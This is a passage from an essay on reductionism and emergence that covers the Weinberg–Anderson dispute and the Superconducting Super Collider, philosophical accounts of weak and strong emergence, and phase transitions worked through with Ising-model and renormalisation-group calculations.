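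Superconductivity is such a case. Weinberg (2008), in *From BCS to the LHC*, argued that Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer's most important achievement was to show that superconductivity requires no new particles or forces, and so does not belong to the "reductionist frontier". But he also described how particle physicists adopted the idea of broken symmetry from work on superconductors. In the early 1960s he helped prove that breaking a symmetry always produces massless particles, which experiments had ruled out. Anderson pointed to superconductors as an exception. Particle theorists generally ignored him because his example did not obey special relativity, but several of them later found the same exception in theories that did. "In fact, Anderson was right," Weinberg wrote. The exception led to the modern account of how particles get their masses, and to the prediction of the Higgs boson.

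Anderson (1991), in *Is Complexity Physics?*, objected to a newspaper article in which two physicists had written that other branches of physics only apply laws known since the 1920s. If broken symmetry and similar ideas are not fundamental, he asked, "what are they?" Weinberg could have granted that these ideas are deep, since he had said in 1987 that solid-state physics is just as profound intellectually. He judged how fundamental a law is only by how close it lies to the source of the arrows of explanation.

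### The Superconducting Super Collider

The choice of word mattered because of money. In 1970, by Martin's figures, particle physics in the United States received about $212 million and basic solid-state research received $56 million, although the American Physical Society's solid-state division had more than twice as many members as its particle division. Anderson later acknowledged that *More Is Different* grew out of "a buildup of resentment and discontent" among his colleagues.

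In January 1987 the Reagan administration decided to build the Superconducting Super Collider, a ring 53 miles around in which protons would collide at energies of 20 trillion electronvolts each. Its best-known target was the Higgs boson. Weinberg put the cost at $4.4 billion in 1986 dollars. By 1993 the London Review of Books put it at $8 billion, and the Cato Institute, a think tank that wanted the project stopped, put it at $11 billion.

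In *The Case Against the SSC* (1987), Anderson wrote that he opposed the collider only because it competed for resources he thought other fields needed more. He pointed out that nobody knew what drives the new high-temperature superconductors or what makes a snowflake, and that high-energy physics would not directly help. In 1991 he told a House task force that large aggregates of matter obey new laws, which do not contradict those of particle physics but are "simply independent of them". Martin notes that this is blunter than the 1972 essay, which said only that people could not derive such laws.

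Weinberg and Anderson both testified before the Senate in August 1993. Weinberg said that physicists had pushed the chain of "why" questions as far as they could without the collider. The chairman then introduced Anderson as a professor of applied physics, and Anderson corrected him: "I like to call myself a fundamental physicist as well." In *Facing Up*, a review of a book by Weinberg, Anderson (2002) recalls testifying that particle physicists were wrong to claim credit for magnetic resonance imaging. Even so, a senator afterwards thanked Weinberg warmly for what such a scan had done for a relative.

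Congress cancelled the project that autumn, after the government had spent about $2 billion on it. Weinberg, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, blamed newly elected members who wanted to cut what they saw as a favour to Texas. Martin also cites the end of the Cold War, a weak economy and the rising prestige of biology, and does not think that philosophy caused the cancellation. But solid-state physicists gave legislators a way to vote against the collider without seeming to oppose science. Weinberg remembered Anderson's testimony as so honest that it probably helped the project.

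None of this settles who was right about the laws. Even if every explanation leads back to particle physics, the collider could still have been a poor use of $8 billion. Weinberg acknowledged as much in 1987, when he called the weight of his argument "a matter of taste and judgement". Anderson could also have been right about the budget even if he was wrong about derivation. According to Weinberg, the savings went into the general budget, but that does not prove that the collider would have taken no money from other fields. The fight over money is a reason to treat the wording with caution, since a phrase like "simply independent" came from a man trying to persuade politicians.

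### Laughlin and Pines on exact effects

The condensed-matter theorists Laughlin and Pines made the stronger claim in earnest in *The Theory of Everything* (2000). They begin with the quantum equation for electrons and atomic nuclei, which contains only the charges and masses of these particles and Planck's constant. For air, rocks and people, this equation is in effect the theory of everything. Physicists know it is correct because its solutions for small molecules agree with experiment.

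Laughlin and Pines add that nobody can solve the equation accurately for more than about ten particles, and that no computer ever will. If describing one particle takes N numbers, describing k particles takes Nᵏ. With a thousand numbers per particle, describing ten particles takes 10³⁰. Physicists therefore use approximations, which they choose with the help of experiments. These methods are least reliable for behaviour without precedent, which is what people most need them for.

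Yet some measurements on large, imperfect samples give exact results. One is the magnetic flux through a thick superconducting ring. All the electron pairs in the ring share a phase θ. Deep inside the metal no current flows, which ties the change of phase along the ring to the magnetic vector potential A by ħ∇θ = 2eA, where e is the size of the electron's charge. After one trip around the ring the phase has to match itself again, so it must have changed by a whole number n of full turns. Adding up both sides around the ring gives

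2πnħ = 2eΦ, and so Φ = n × h/2e

where Φ is the flux. The type of metal has dropped out, along with its impurities and the strength of the attraction between electrons. In the quantum Hall effect, which appears in thin layers of electrons in a strong magnetic field, the ratio of the current to the sideways voltage likewise sits at whole-number multiples of e²/h. Here the explanation is *localisation*, the trapping of electrons by disorder.

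Laughlin and Pines argue that approximate calculations cannot predict exact results, so nobody can deduce these effects from the equation. They attribute the effects to "higher organizing principles", such as broken symmetry and localisation, which would give the same results "even if the Theory of Everything were changed". They believe "there is no link" that would allow such a deduction, though many physicists assume that one exists and that someone will find it.

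They call a stable state of matter a *quantum protectorate* if its general low-energy properties depend on an organising principle "and nothing else". The simplest example is a crystalline insulator. It carries sound at low energies whatever its atoms are, so measuring the sound reveals little about the atoms.

### Whether exactness rules out deduction

An approximate calculation can establish an exact result if the quantity can take only certain separate values. If an exact argument shows that a number is whole and a rough calculation places it between 2.9 and 3.1, the number is 3. Likewise, an exact argument shows that the flux through the ring comes in steps of h/2e, and the rough calculation only has to show that the metal becomes a superconductor with charge carriers of 2e. Weinberg considered the same puzzle in 2008, since the theory of Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer is approximate.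 He concluded that zero resistance and exact flux steps follow solely from the breaking of a symmetry of the microscopic equations, whatever mechanism breaks it.

A result that is insensitive to microscopic detail can still follow from a microscopic theory. If a hundred different theories all imply it, each one does. Boyle's law holds for gases of very different molecules, and Maxwell still derived it from molecules in motion. The phrase "even if the Theory of Everything were changed" also can't cover every change, because a theory in which the carriers had a different charge would give different flux steps.

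Insensitivity does block inference from the large scale down to the small. Crowther (2014), in *Appearing Out of Nowhere*, bases an account of emergence on this. She argues that low-energy physics is autonomous because it leaves open which high-energy theory lies beneath it, and that such emergence can occur with or without reduction. Laughlin and Pines use the point well against hopes for a final theory. They suggest that the standard model may itself describe something like a protectorate, in which case low-energy experiments could never reveal what underlies it. That is a serious difficulty for anyone trying to follow Weinberg's arrows to their source, but it does not stop a physicist who already has the microscopic theory from reasoning upwards.

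The memory problem rules out a complete table of the wavefunction, but many calculations don't need one. The neural network that recovered ammonia's two pyramids in 2026 used a good approximation of the wavefunction of 14 particles.

Laughlin and Pines are most convincing when they argue that someone locked in a room with the equation and no experiments could not figure out the rules that govern protectorates. The history of superconductivity supports this claim about blind prediction. They go too far with the cuprates, copper-based materials that superconduct at unusually high temperatures. Because many people had tried and failed to explain these materials from the microscopic equations, Laughlin and Pines judged in 2000 that such an explanation was probably impossible "as a matter of principle".

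### Morrison's defence of principles

In *Emergence, Reduction, and Theoretical Principles*, the philosopher Margaret Morrison (2006) defends organising principles more carefully. She renames them "theoretical principles" because she means processes that produce behaviour, and "organising" might suggest only a system of classification. She agrees that physicists need a detailed model to say how the symmetry breaks in a superconductor and at what temperature, but argues that they can derive infinite conductivity without one, so that derivation would survive if the accepted model proved wrong. She concludes that principles such as broken symmetry deserve to be called fundamental, and that emergent phenomena arise from their parts but are not explained by or predicted from them.

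Morrison cites Weinberg's own derivations for the physics but draws the opposite conclusion from them. She is right that a principle explains something that separate calculations would miss. Perfect calculations for lead and mercury would each yield flux steps of h/2e, but the agreement between them would look like a coincidence. She has less support for her further claim that deriving the principles from the microscopic equations is "not really possible", for which she relies mainly on the arguments from exactness and insensitivity.

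Her best evidence against a simple picture of parts and wholes is the fractional quantum Hall effect. Many electrons acting together in a magnetic field produce particles with exactly a third or a fifth of an electron's charge, although no electron has split. Knowing what the system is made of gives no hint of these fractional charges, but working out how the electrons interact might. The effect is therefore stronger evidence against Weinberg's petty reductionism, which he had already given up, than against his grand reductionism.

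### What still divides them

In *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories*, Castellani (2000) finds that both camps accept emergence but disagree about what follows from it. Anderson and Weinberg both held that ordinary matter obeys one set of laws and that each level needs its own concepts. Neither expected the discovery of new particles to help explain superconductors. In 2002 Anderson put their agreement at 99 per cent.

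The remaining 1 per cent concerned what Weinberg called free-standing principles. Weinberg held that chemistry and psychology have none, because every principle in them needs an explanation from a more basic science. Anderson replied that science is "more web than tree". He wrote that irreversibility, broken symmetry and adaptive evolution connect many sciences and do not necessarily involve the details of the underlying fields. Natural selection illustrates both views. Its logic applies to anything that makes varying copies of itself, whatever it is made of, but only chemistry explains why such things exist on Earth. Here the two physicists disagree about which of these facts to call fundamental, and the choice does not affect any prediction.

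The other open claim is that no deductive link exists. Laughlin and Pines assert this, and Weinberg denied it. Anderson leaned towards Laughlin and Pines in his 1991 testimony but was more guarded in 2001. He wrote that a "perverse reader" could imagine a super-Einstein who foresaw at least the outlines of what happens at the next scale, but that neither Einstein nor Feynman had managed to solve superconductivity. This argument concerns what people can do, so it doesn't rule out derivation in principle.

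## Philosophical arguments about weak and strong emergence

Laughlin and Pines denied that anyone could deduce the whole from its parts. British philosophers had been saying something similar about chemistry and the mind since the 1840s.

### Mill, Broad and the mathematical archangel

John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), distinguished two ways in which causes combine. When two forces push a ball, the result is the sum of what each would do alone, but chemical reactions don't work like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Mill's point with an acid and a base, which react to give salt and water:

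NaOH + HCl → NaCl + H₂O

When an acid and a base react to form salt water, the result is in no sense the sum of what each does separately. Mill called such effects *heteropathic*, and believed that chemistry and biology have heteropathic laws. But an effect can be deducible without being a sum, just as the area of a rectangle can be calculated from the lengths of its sides without being their sum.

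The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad made a stronger claim in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He called a whole's behaviour emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how the parts are arranged in it and how they behave separately and in other combinations. Broad still thought that the parts determine such behaviour, as when silver and chlorine always make silver chloride with the same properties. But the link between the elements and the compound would be a separate basic law, which he called a *trans-ordinal law*. People could discover such laws by experience but never deduce them from knowledge of the parts, as Closer to Truth's *Broad's Emergent Mind and Psychic Psi Factors* explains.

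Broad then imagined a *mathematical archangel* with unlimited mathematical skill and the power to perceive atoms. If chemistry were only the mechanics of small particles, the archangel could work out the structure of ammonia and predict that it dissolves easily in water, but not what it smells like. At most, the archangel could predict what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it.

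Broad's claim about chemistry was tentative and depended on the fact that nobody in 1925 could explain chemical compounds mechanically. He meant his claim about smell to hold however chemistry turned out.

The chemical claim ran into trouble within two years. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied the new quantum mechanics to two hydrogen atoms. Let a and b be the lowest states of an electron around the first and second nucleus. Either electron can be at either nucleus, so Heitler and London combined the two possibilities:

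ψ = a(1) b(2) + a(2) b(1)

The energy of this state is lowest when the nuclei are a short distance apart, so the atoms bind. With a minus sign in place of the plus, the atoms repel. The simplest version of the calculation gives about two-thirds of the measured bond strength. The calculation uses the same laws that apply to a single atom, and no trans-ordinal law.

The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that quantum mechanics, rather than philosophical criticism, caused the decline of British emergentism. Hilbert and Sartenaer present evidence against this account in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*. Even if they are right about why the movement declined, the deduction of a chemical bond from quantum mechanics refutes the claim that nobody could deduce one. That deduction covered only one molecule, though, and Hendry's arguments about isomers and symmetry keep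 a version of the chemical claim defensible.

### Weak emergence

Modern philosophers usually distinguish weak emergence from strong emergence. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gave the best-known definition of the weak kind. A large-scale state of a system is *weakly emergent* if it can be derived from the external conditions and the rule for how the system's parts change over time, but only by simulation. The external conditions include the system's starting state and any outside influences or chance events.

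Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell survives if two or three of them are. One pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly and throws off smaller patterns. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps.

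Bedau wrote that the definition of weak emergence does not depend on human limitations. A calculator like the one Laplace imagined would be much faster than we are but "would still need to simulate". Weakly emergent behavior can therefore be predicted, but only by running the simulation far enough.

Bedau's definition requires that no derivation other than simulation exists, but for cases such as the R pentomino we know only that nobody has found one. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Jessica Wilson's 2013 objection that weak emergence is therefore only about knowledge. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, had already argued that whether a simulation can be compressed does not depend on our mental abilities. That makes the definition objective, but someone still has to show that a given system has no shortcut.

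### Strong emergence and consciousness

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers defined the strong kind in a workshop paper that preceded a better-known chapter of 2006. According to Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, a phenomenon is *strongly emergent* if truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level. (Chalmers also uses "weak" more loosely than Bedau, for anything that is unexpected given the lower-level principles.)

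Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of strong emergence: consciousness, the fact that it feels like something to be a person. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could not deduce what it is like to see red, and that a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness seems logically possible. If so, facts about consciousness do not follow from physical facts. Chalmers still expects that an exact copy of someone's brain would have the same experiences, because extra basic laws would connect brain states with experiences. He notes that Broad's trans-ordinal laws were much the same idea.

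The state of the components fixes the experience, but only with extra laws beyond those of the components. So strong emergence rules out both derivation in principle and determination, if determination means that the components' own state and laws settle everything.

Chalmers argues that nothing besides consciousness needs such laws. A being like Laplace's demon that knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce the facts of chemistry, biology and economics. Someone who knows where every atom is at every moment can work out where the molecules are, even if the laws for molecules don't follow from the laws for atoms. But this being starts with the entire history of the world's particles, while a physicist making predictions has only the laws and the state at one time. Chalmers recognises this difference and describes an intermediate case in which special laws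 take effect when certain large configurations occur. He knows of no compelling evidence for this, though he thinks measurement in some interpretations of quantum mechanics is the most promising place to look.

Many philosophers reject the argument about the colour-blind scientist. They say that a scientist who sees red for the first time gains a new ability, or a new way of thinking about a fact they already knew. But even if Chalmers is right, consciousness may not matter for predicting behaviour, because he allows that it could be a new quality with no effect on anything physical. In that case the archangel could predict every word someone says about the smell of ammonia without knowing what it smells like.

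### Where Anderson's claim fits

Anderson's crystals and superconductors are weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense, because they are surprising but follow from known laws. Most of them don't seem to meet Bedau's stricter definition. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer found a shortcut that avoided simulating the electrons in a metal one by one, and the magnetic flux steps in a superconducting ring follow from a few lines of algebra. Bedau's large systems are hard to predict because their parts interact in complicated ways, whereas the large systems in Anderson's best examples do something simple that nobody had thought of.

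Anderson could therefore be accused of mistaking a limit of human knowledge for a fact about nature. In *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, Carroll and Parola (2024) cite Anderson's essay for the word "unpredictable" and object that such words "seem to be about human judgments rather than objective qualities". They also point out that a result that seems impossible to derive may not have been derived yet. Mainwood's doctoral thesis, *Is More Different?* (2006), is about physicists who hold views like Anderson's. Mainwood calls them "New Emergentists" and considers their position a recognisable version of the older metaphysical one.

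The charge is only partly fair to the 1972 essay, because Anderson denied that we have an ability, and a claim about ability is supposed to be about people. The charge fits his later statement to Congress much better, since there he called the laws of large aggregates "simply independent" of those of particle physics.

### Multiple realisation

Anderson also held that each science needs its own concepts. Hilary Putnam in the 1960s and Jerry Fodor in *Special Sciences* (1974) argued that the higher sciences would keep theirs even if everybody knew all of physics. Putnam's example was pain, which people and octopuses might share despite having very different nervous systems. Fodor's was money, and the economic law that bad money drives out good. The argument about money goes like this:

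1. Physically very different things can serve as money, such as coins, strings of shells and signatures on cheques.
2. To reduce a law about money to physics, someone would have to match money with a single physical kind, of the sort that laws of physics mention.
3. There is no such kind, because the things that serve as money have nothing relevant in common physically.
4. So nobody can reduce the laws about money to physics, although every payment is a physical event.

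The best reply is to reject step 2, because a reduction can be done case by case. Temperature involves the motion of molecules in a gas but not in empty space filled with radiation, and physicists can derive the thermal behaviour of each from its own components. Similarly, someone with enough computing power could derive what happens in an economy that uses coins and, separately, in one that uses cheques.

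Fodor could answer that deriving each economy separately would miss what the economies have in common. Morrison made the same point about superconducting rings of lead and mercury. That point is a good reason to keep economics, whose explanations cover many cases at once, but it doesn't make any particular economy impossible to derive from its parts. Multiple realisation therefore supports the independence of higher-level explanation and gives little support to the claim that aggregates are unpredictable.

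### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim, a Korean-American philosopher, thought that this independence created a serious problem. If a higher-level state such as thirst is something over and above its physical basis, it seems to have nothing left to cause when a thirsty person reaches for a glass.

1. The thirst depends on a state of the brain but is not identical to it.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Here the brain state is enough to make the arm move.
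3. If an event has one sufficient cause, nothing else causes it at the same time, unless there are two independent causes, as when two bullets hit a victim at once.
4. The thirst and the brain state are not independent in the way that two bullets are.
5. So the thirst does not cause the arm to move.

Thirst can't cause another mental state either, such as a wish for lemonade, because it could only do so by causing the brain state that wish depends on. Kim's solution was to give up step 1 wherever possible and reduce mental states to physical ones, so that they can be causes.

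Other philosophers reject step 3. In an example from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but nobody concludes that its being red had no effect. "Red" is the better explanation, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. In the same way, a thirsty person would still have reached for the glass if a few neurons had fired differently, so thirst can have an effect even if the brain state was enough to cause the reach. Step 3 would also rule out too much, since it would deny causal powers to molecules as well as minds.

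Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, approaches the dispute by trying to measure which scales of description make an irreducible contribution to how a system works causally. A computer, for example, can be described in terms of its circuits, its machine code or its operating system. Any such measure has to assume some account of what a causal contribution is, and Kim's critics and defenders disagree about that.

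Kim's argument is more powerful against strong emergence that changes behaviour. Carroll and Parola argue that either a theory of the parts correctly predicts what the whole does, in which case the behaviour is deducible, or it predicts wrongly, in which case the theory is wrong or incomplete. They conclude that consciousness could be strongly emergent only if quantum field theory, the basis of particle physics, made false predictions about electrons in the brain. This does not fully answer Chalmers, who allows that consciousness might have no physical effects. It is a good answer to anyone who thinks that strongly emergent states change how particles move, because experiments on electrons could test that claim.

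### Yudkowsky's complaint

Some critics think the word "emergence" is useless. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, accepted the verb, as in "chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms", as long as a specific model comes with it. He objected to using the noun as an explanation, because someone who learns that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon "can make no new predictions" about it. He also argued that the usual definition, that high-level behaviour arises from interactions between low-level elements, fits everything larger than a quark. *Is Emergence Magic?* quotes an exchange in which a commenter called superconductivity and ferromagnetism perfect examples of emergence. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism are emergent too.

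*Is Emergence Magic?* complains that Yudkowsky ignored the leading proponents of emergence and attacked weaker versions. A better defence is a definition that some claims of emergence fail to meet, and Carroll and Parola supply one. Let a be the exact state of the components, and let E be the rule that moves it forward by one step of time. Let Φ be a coarse-graining, and F a proposed rule for the coarse-grained state. The large-scale theory emerges from the small-scale one if

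Φ(E(a)) = F(Φ(a))

at least approximately, and within a stated range of conditions. On the left, someone follows all the components and then coarse-grains the result. On the right, they coarse-grain first and apply only the large-scale rule. Both routes have to lead to the same place.

Most coarse-grainings fail this test. One example is describing the Game of Life only by the number of live cells. A square block of four live cells never changes, while four live cells scattered far apart all die at the next step. Both patterns start with a count of four, so no rule based on the count alone can predict both outcomes. Describing the Earth by the position and momentum of its centre of mass passes the test, because astronomers can predict its orbit from these without knowing anything about its individual atoms. If they kept the position but discarded the momentum, they could no longer predict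 the orbit.

Calling something emergent in this sense means claiming that a particular coarse description of it is enough to predict that description's future, and observations can prove the claim wrong. The description must also contain some information, since one that gives every state the same label passes the test trivially. Yudkowsky's remark about non-superconductivity is still correct, because an ordinary metal obeys a simple large-scale law relating current to voltage and so passes too. The definition does not explain why some metals superconduct, and people who use "emergent" as if it were an explanation deserve the criticism.

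### Four types of emergence

Carroll, a physicist, and Parola use this equation to sort emergence into types without mentioning surprise or novelty.

| Type | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The equation holds, but the small-scale theory need not have separate parts | Classical mechanics, from quantum mechanics |
| 1, local | Each large-scale part consists of a particular group of nearby small parts | A fluid, from molecules |
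| 2, nonlocal | Large-scale things depend on small parts that may be widely scattered | A mental state, or a treaty between countries |
| 3, augmented | The large-scale theory has new variables that the small parts do not fix | Consciousness, on some theories |

Types 0 to 2 are weak emergence in the traditional sense, and Type 3 is close to strong emergence. Anderson's broken symmetries appear to belong to Type 1. Carroll and Parola say that the spins throughout a magnet end up pointing the same way, but each still responds only to its surroundings.

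They subdivide Type 1 by the length of the shortest computer program that can specify the coarse-graining. For a fluid the program can be short, because density and pressure have simple formulas. They count the glider, a five-cell pattern that travels across the Game of Life, as incompressible, because any definition of it is about as long as a list of its cells. They offer program length as an objective substitute for surprise, but it doesn't work well. A list of five cells is very short. The magnetisation of a magnet is only an average, and the shared phase that defines a superconductor also takes little space to write down, yet superconductivity puzzled physicists for decades. They struggled to find the right coarse-graining, which can be very hard to think of even when it is short.

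The most useful part of the scheme for Anderson's question is a possibility that Carroll and Parola consider unlikely. They write the next state of each component as a sum of three terms:

next state = own behaviour + effect of neighbours + σ × extra effect

The factor σ depends on the state of the whole system and is zero whenever only a few components interact. Particle physicists usually experiment on a few particles at a time, so they would never see its effect. The effect might appear only when atoms are arranged as a brain, for example. The emergence is of Type 2 if σ depends only on the other components, and of Type 3 if it depends on new large-scale variables.

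Carroll and Parola say that current physics gives no reason to expect such an effect. But the possibility shows that "knowing the parts" is ambiguous. It could mean knowing how the parts behave in small experiments, or knowing the laws they obey in every arrangement. Broad's definition of emergence used the narrower meaning, since it covered the parts "separately or in other combinations" but not in the whole itself. Anderson assumed that the laws from small experiments hold everywhere. Evidence of an extra term would therefore count against both the constructionist hypothesis and the reductionist hypothesis, which he accepted.

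### More than one ladder

These definitions compare two levels at a time. Anderson arranged the sciences in a single hierarchy. In *The Logic of Emergence*, Wolpert and Krakauer (2026) question whether one hierarchy is enough. They use model theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies how theories relate to the structures they describe, to examine how genetics emerges from chemistry, psychology from neurobiology, and collective behaviour from the laws that govern individuals.

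Wolpert and Krakauer show that scientific fields can be related by several *partial orders* at once. A partial order is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked but never forms a circle. One ranking might not be enough because, for example, astronomy ranks above psychology by the size of the things it studies, but nobody expects to derive facts about planets from facts about minds. Wolpert and Krakauer also consider a different relation between fields, which does allow circles, and show that under this relation all the sciences might have to collapse into one. This result concerns what is logically possible and doesn't establish that physics, chemistry and biology actually form a circle.

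Weinberg could accept that there are several ways to order the sciences and still say that his arrows of explanation follow the one that matters. Having several orderings would be a bigger problem for Anderson, because much of his confidence that psychology can't be worked out from physics came from the number of levels between them, and that number would depend on which ordering he used.

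## Phase transitions and the limit of infinite size

Anderson held that physicists must treat a large system as infinite to give an exact description of a change such as freezing. Most physicists agree, on mathematical grounds. But every magnet and kettle of water is finite, so the standard theory appears to rule out changes that people see every day.

### Why a finite system has no sharp transition

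A *phase transition* is an abrupt change in a material's large-scale properties. Water boils, for example, and iron loses its magnetism when someone heats it above 1,043 K. Physicists derive such changes from *statistical mechanics*, which gives every arrangement of the components a probability. At temperature T, an arrangement s with energy E(s) has the probability

P(s) = e^(−E(s)/kT) / Z, with Z = Σ e^(−E(s)/kT)

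where k is Boltzmann's constant and the sum runs over all arrangements. The *free energy* is F = −kT ln Z. Magnetisation, density and heat capacity all follow from F by taking derivatives, so none of them can jump unless F has a kink or a break.

For N atoms that each point up or down, the partition function Z is a sum of 2ᴺ terms, each of which changes smoothly with temperature. A finite sum of smooth functions is smooth, and because Z is always positive, its logarithm is smooth too. The free energy, F = −kT ln Z, therefore has no kinks for any finite N.

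An infinite sum can behave differently. In the *thermodynamic limit*, physicists let the number of components go to infinity at fixed density and calculate the free energy per component:

f = lim F/N as N → ∞

In the limit of infinite size, f can have kinks, and *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) defines phase transitions as these kinks. Physicists took time to accept that they needed this limit. Butterfield (2011) recounts in *Less is Different* that Hendrik Kramers put the question to a vote at a meeting in 1937. In 1944, Lars Onsager derived a phase transition from the sum Z alone by taking the limit.

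### The Ising model

Onsager solved the two-dimensional version of the *Ising model*, the standard simple model of a magnet. Each site of a grid holds a spin s, which is +1 (up) or −1 (down). The energy is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − h Σ sᵢ

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbours and favours pairs that agree. The second represents an external magnetic field of strength h.

This model is hard to solve because every spin depends on its neighbours, which depend on theirs. *Mean-field theory* avoids the difficulty by replacing each neighbour with the average spin m. A spin with z neighbours then feels a field of strength zJm. The average of a single spin in a field h is tanh(h/kT), so without an external field m has to satisfy

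m = tanh(m Tc/T), with Tc = zJ/k

Above the *critical temperature* Tc, the only solution is m = 0, and the magnet has no overall direction. Below Tc two more solutions appear, one up and one down. Their size is about 0.96 at half the critical temperature, 0.53 at 0.9 Tc and 0.17 at 0.99 Tc. The equation therefore predicts that a magnet loses its magnetism at a definite temperature.

It gets the details wrong. Just below Tc, the equation gives

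m ≈ √3 (1 − T/Tc)^β, with β = 1/2

β is a *critical exponent*, a number that describes how fast something changes near the critical point. Menon and Callender, in *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes*, put the observed value at about 0.32. The difference is easy to see. When the temperature gets ten times closer to Tc, m should shrink by a factor of 3.2 according to mean-field theory, but in reality it shrinks by about 2.1.

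Mean-field theory fails because it ignores fluctuations. Near Tc, neighbouring spins line up in patches, and the typical patch size, called the *correlation length*, becomes very large. Density fluctuations in a fluid grow similarly near its critical point, and the fluid turns milky when they become as large as the wavelength of light (Vojta, 2007, *Computing Quantum Phase Transitions*).

### How long a finite magnet keeps its direction

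Without an external field, reversing every spin in a finite Ising magnet leaves its energy unchanged. The magnet will eventually flip, so its exact average magnetisation is zero at every temperature. Only an infinite magnet can break this symmetry permanently, but a finite one of modest size comes very close.

A square block of L × L spins can flip without all its spins turning at once. A wall between an up region and a down region moves across it. Each pair of opposed neighbours along the wall costs an energy of 2J, though the effective cost is lower because the wall can take many different paths. At half the critical temperature, Onsager's solution puts it at 1.42 kT per spin of wall. Heat rarely supplies enough energy for a long wall, so the typical time before a flip is roughly

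time ≈ t₀ e^(1.42 L)

where t₀ is the time a single spin takes to flip. If t₀ is a trillionth of a second, a block 10 spins wide flips after about a microsecond and a block 30 wide after about a month. A block 50 wide, with only 2,500 spins, would take some 180 billion years. (This leaves out factors that grow much more slowly than the exponential.) In three dimensions the wall is a surface, so the exponent grows with L² and the time rises even faster.

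The response to an external field also sharpens with size. Well below Tc, N spins hold together like one giant spin. If m₀ is their average in one direction, and the magnet has time to settle, then

m ≈ m₀ tanh(N m₀ h/kT)

This curve is smooth for every finite N. But it switches from −m₀ to +m₀ over a range of fields about kT/(N m₀) wide, and for 10²⁰ spins no instrument could distinguish that from a jump.

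### The renormalisation group

Physicists explained the value 0.32 only in the 1970s, with the *renormalisation group*, which coarse-grains a system repeatedly. In Menon and Callender's example, a single spin replaces each 3 × 3 block of spins in an Ising grid and points the way most of the block's spins did. The result is another Ising magnet, with a coarser grid and a different coupling strength K = J/kT.

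For blocks of three spins on a triangular grid, a simple version of the calculation takes two lines. Suppose the majority of a block points up. All three spins may be up, with weight e^(3K), or any one of them may be down, with weight e^(−K) each. The average of any one spin is then

Φ = (e^(3K) + e^(−K)) / (e^(3K) + 3e^(−K))

Two links connect each pair of neighbouring blocks, so the coupling between blocks is approximately

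K′ = 2KΦ²

If a magnet's coupling K starts at 0.30, it falls to 0.28, then 0.25, and eventually to zero as one views the magnet more coarsely. This magnet is above its critical temperature and looks increasingly disordered. If K starts at 0.37, it rises to 0.39 and then 0.44, and the magnet looks increasingly ordered. At the critical temperature, K stays at 0.336, a *fixed point*, so the magnet looks the same at every scale.

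The exponents come from how quickly a magnet moves away from the fixed point. Each step multiplies a small deviation in K by 1.624 and shrinks all lengths, measured in grid spacings, by a factor of √3. If the correlation length grows as 1/(deviation)^ν, then

ν = ln √3 / ln 1.624 ≈ 1.13

The exact value for a two-dimensional Ising magnet is 1, and mean-field theory gives 1/2.

A real magnet has many more parameters, such as forces between distant atoms. Most of these parameters shrink with each coarse-graining, until they no longer affect the large-scale behaviour. Magnets made of different parts therefore approach the same fixed point and have the same exponents, which is called *universality*. According to Vojta, only the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the material matter.

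Universality also connects magnets with fluids. A small cell of a fluid can be full or empty, much as a spin can be up or down, and the density difference between liquid and vapour corresponds to the magnetisation. Water at its critical point (647 K) has the same exponents as a three-dimensional magnet whose spins point along one axis.

| System | β |
|---|---|
| Mean-field theory, for any system | 1/2 |
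| Two-dimensional magnets with one axis | 1/8 |
| Three-dimensional magnets with one axis, and fluids | about 0.32 |
| Three-dimensional magnets whose spins can point in any direction | about 0.35 |

### Effective field theories

Particle physicists use the same idea to build theories that leave out whatever happens at very short distances. Luu and Meißner (2019), in *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective*, explain how to construct such an *effective field theory*. Physicists choose the particles that matter at the energies they care about and make sure that the deeper theory's energy scale is much higher. They then write down every interaction the symmetries allow and rank these by powers of the ratio between the two energies. They need only a finite number of terms to reach a given accuracy.

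In the 1930s Enrico Fermi described how a neutron decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino as if everything happened at a single point. Physicists now know that a heavy particle, the W boson, carries the interaction. Its mass corresponds to about 80 billion electronvolts, while the decay releases about one million electronvolts. The error from leaving the boson out depends on the square of the ratio of the decay energy to the boson's mass energy, so it is less than one part in a billion. Fermi's theory breaks down at around 100 billion electronvolts, where experiments can detect the boson.

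Symmetry determines which terms appear but not their coefficients, which physicists have to measure or calculate from the deeper theory. Luu and Meißner argue that everything an effective theory predicts could in principle be deduced from the level below, although they admit that this may be impossible in practice. As with Boyle's law, the predictions come from the components only if physicists calculate the coefficients instead of measuring them.

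Most particle physicists now regard the standard model as an effective theory. Castellani describes two reactions. Weinberg and others expect a final theory underneath it, while Silvan Schweber and Tian Yu Cao, who write on the history and philosophy of physics, think physics may only ever produce an endless tower of effective theories.

### Whether the explanation needs infinity

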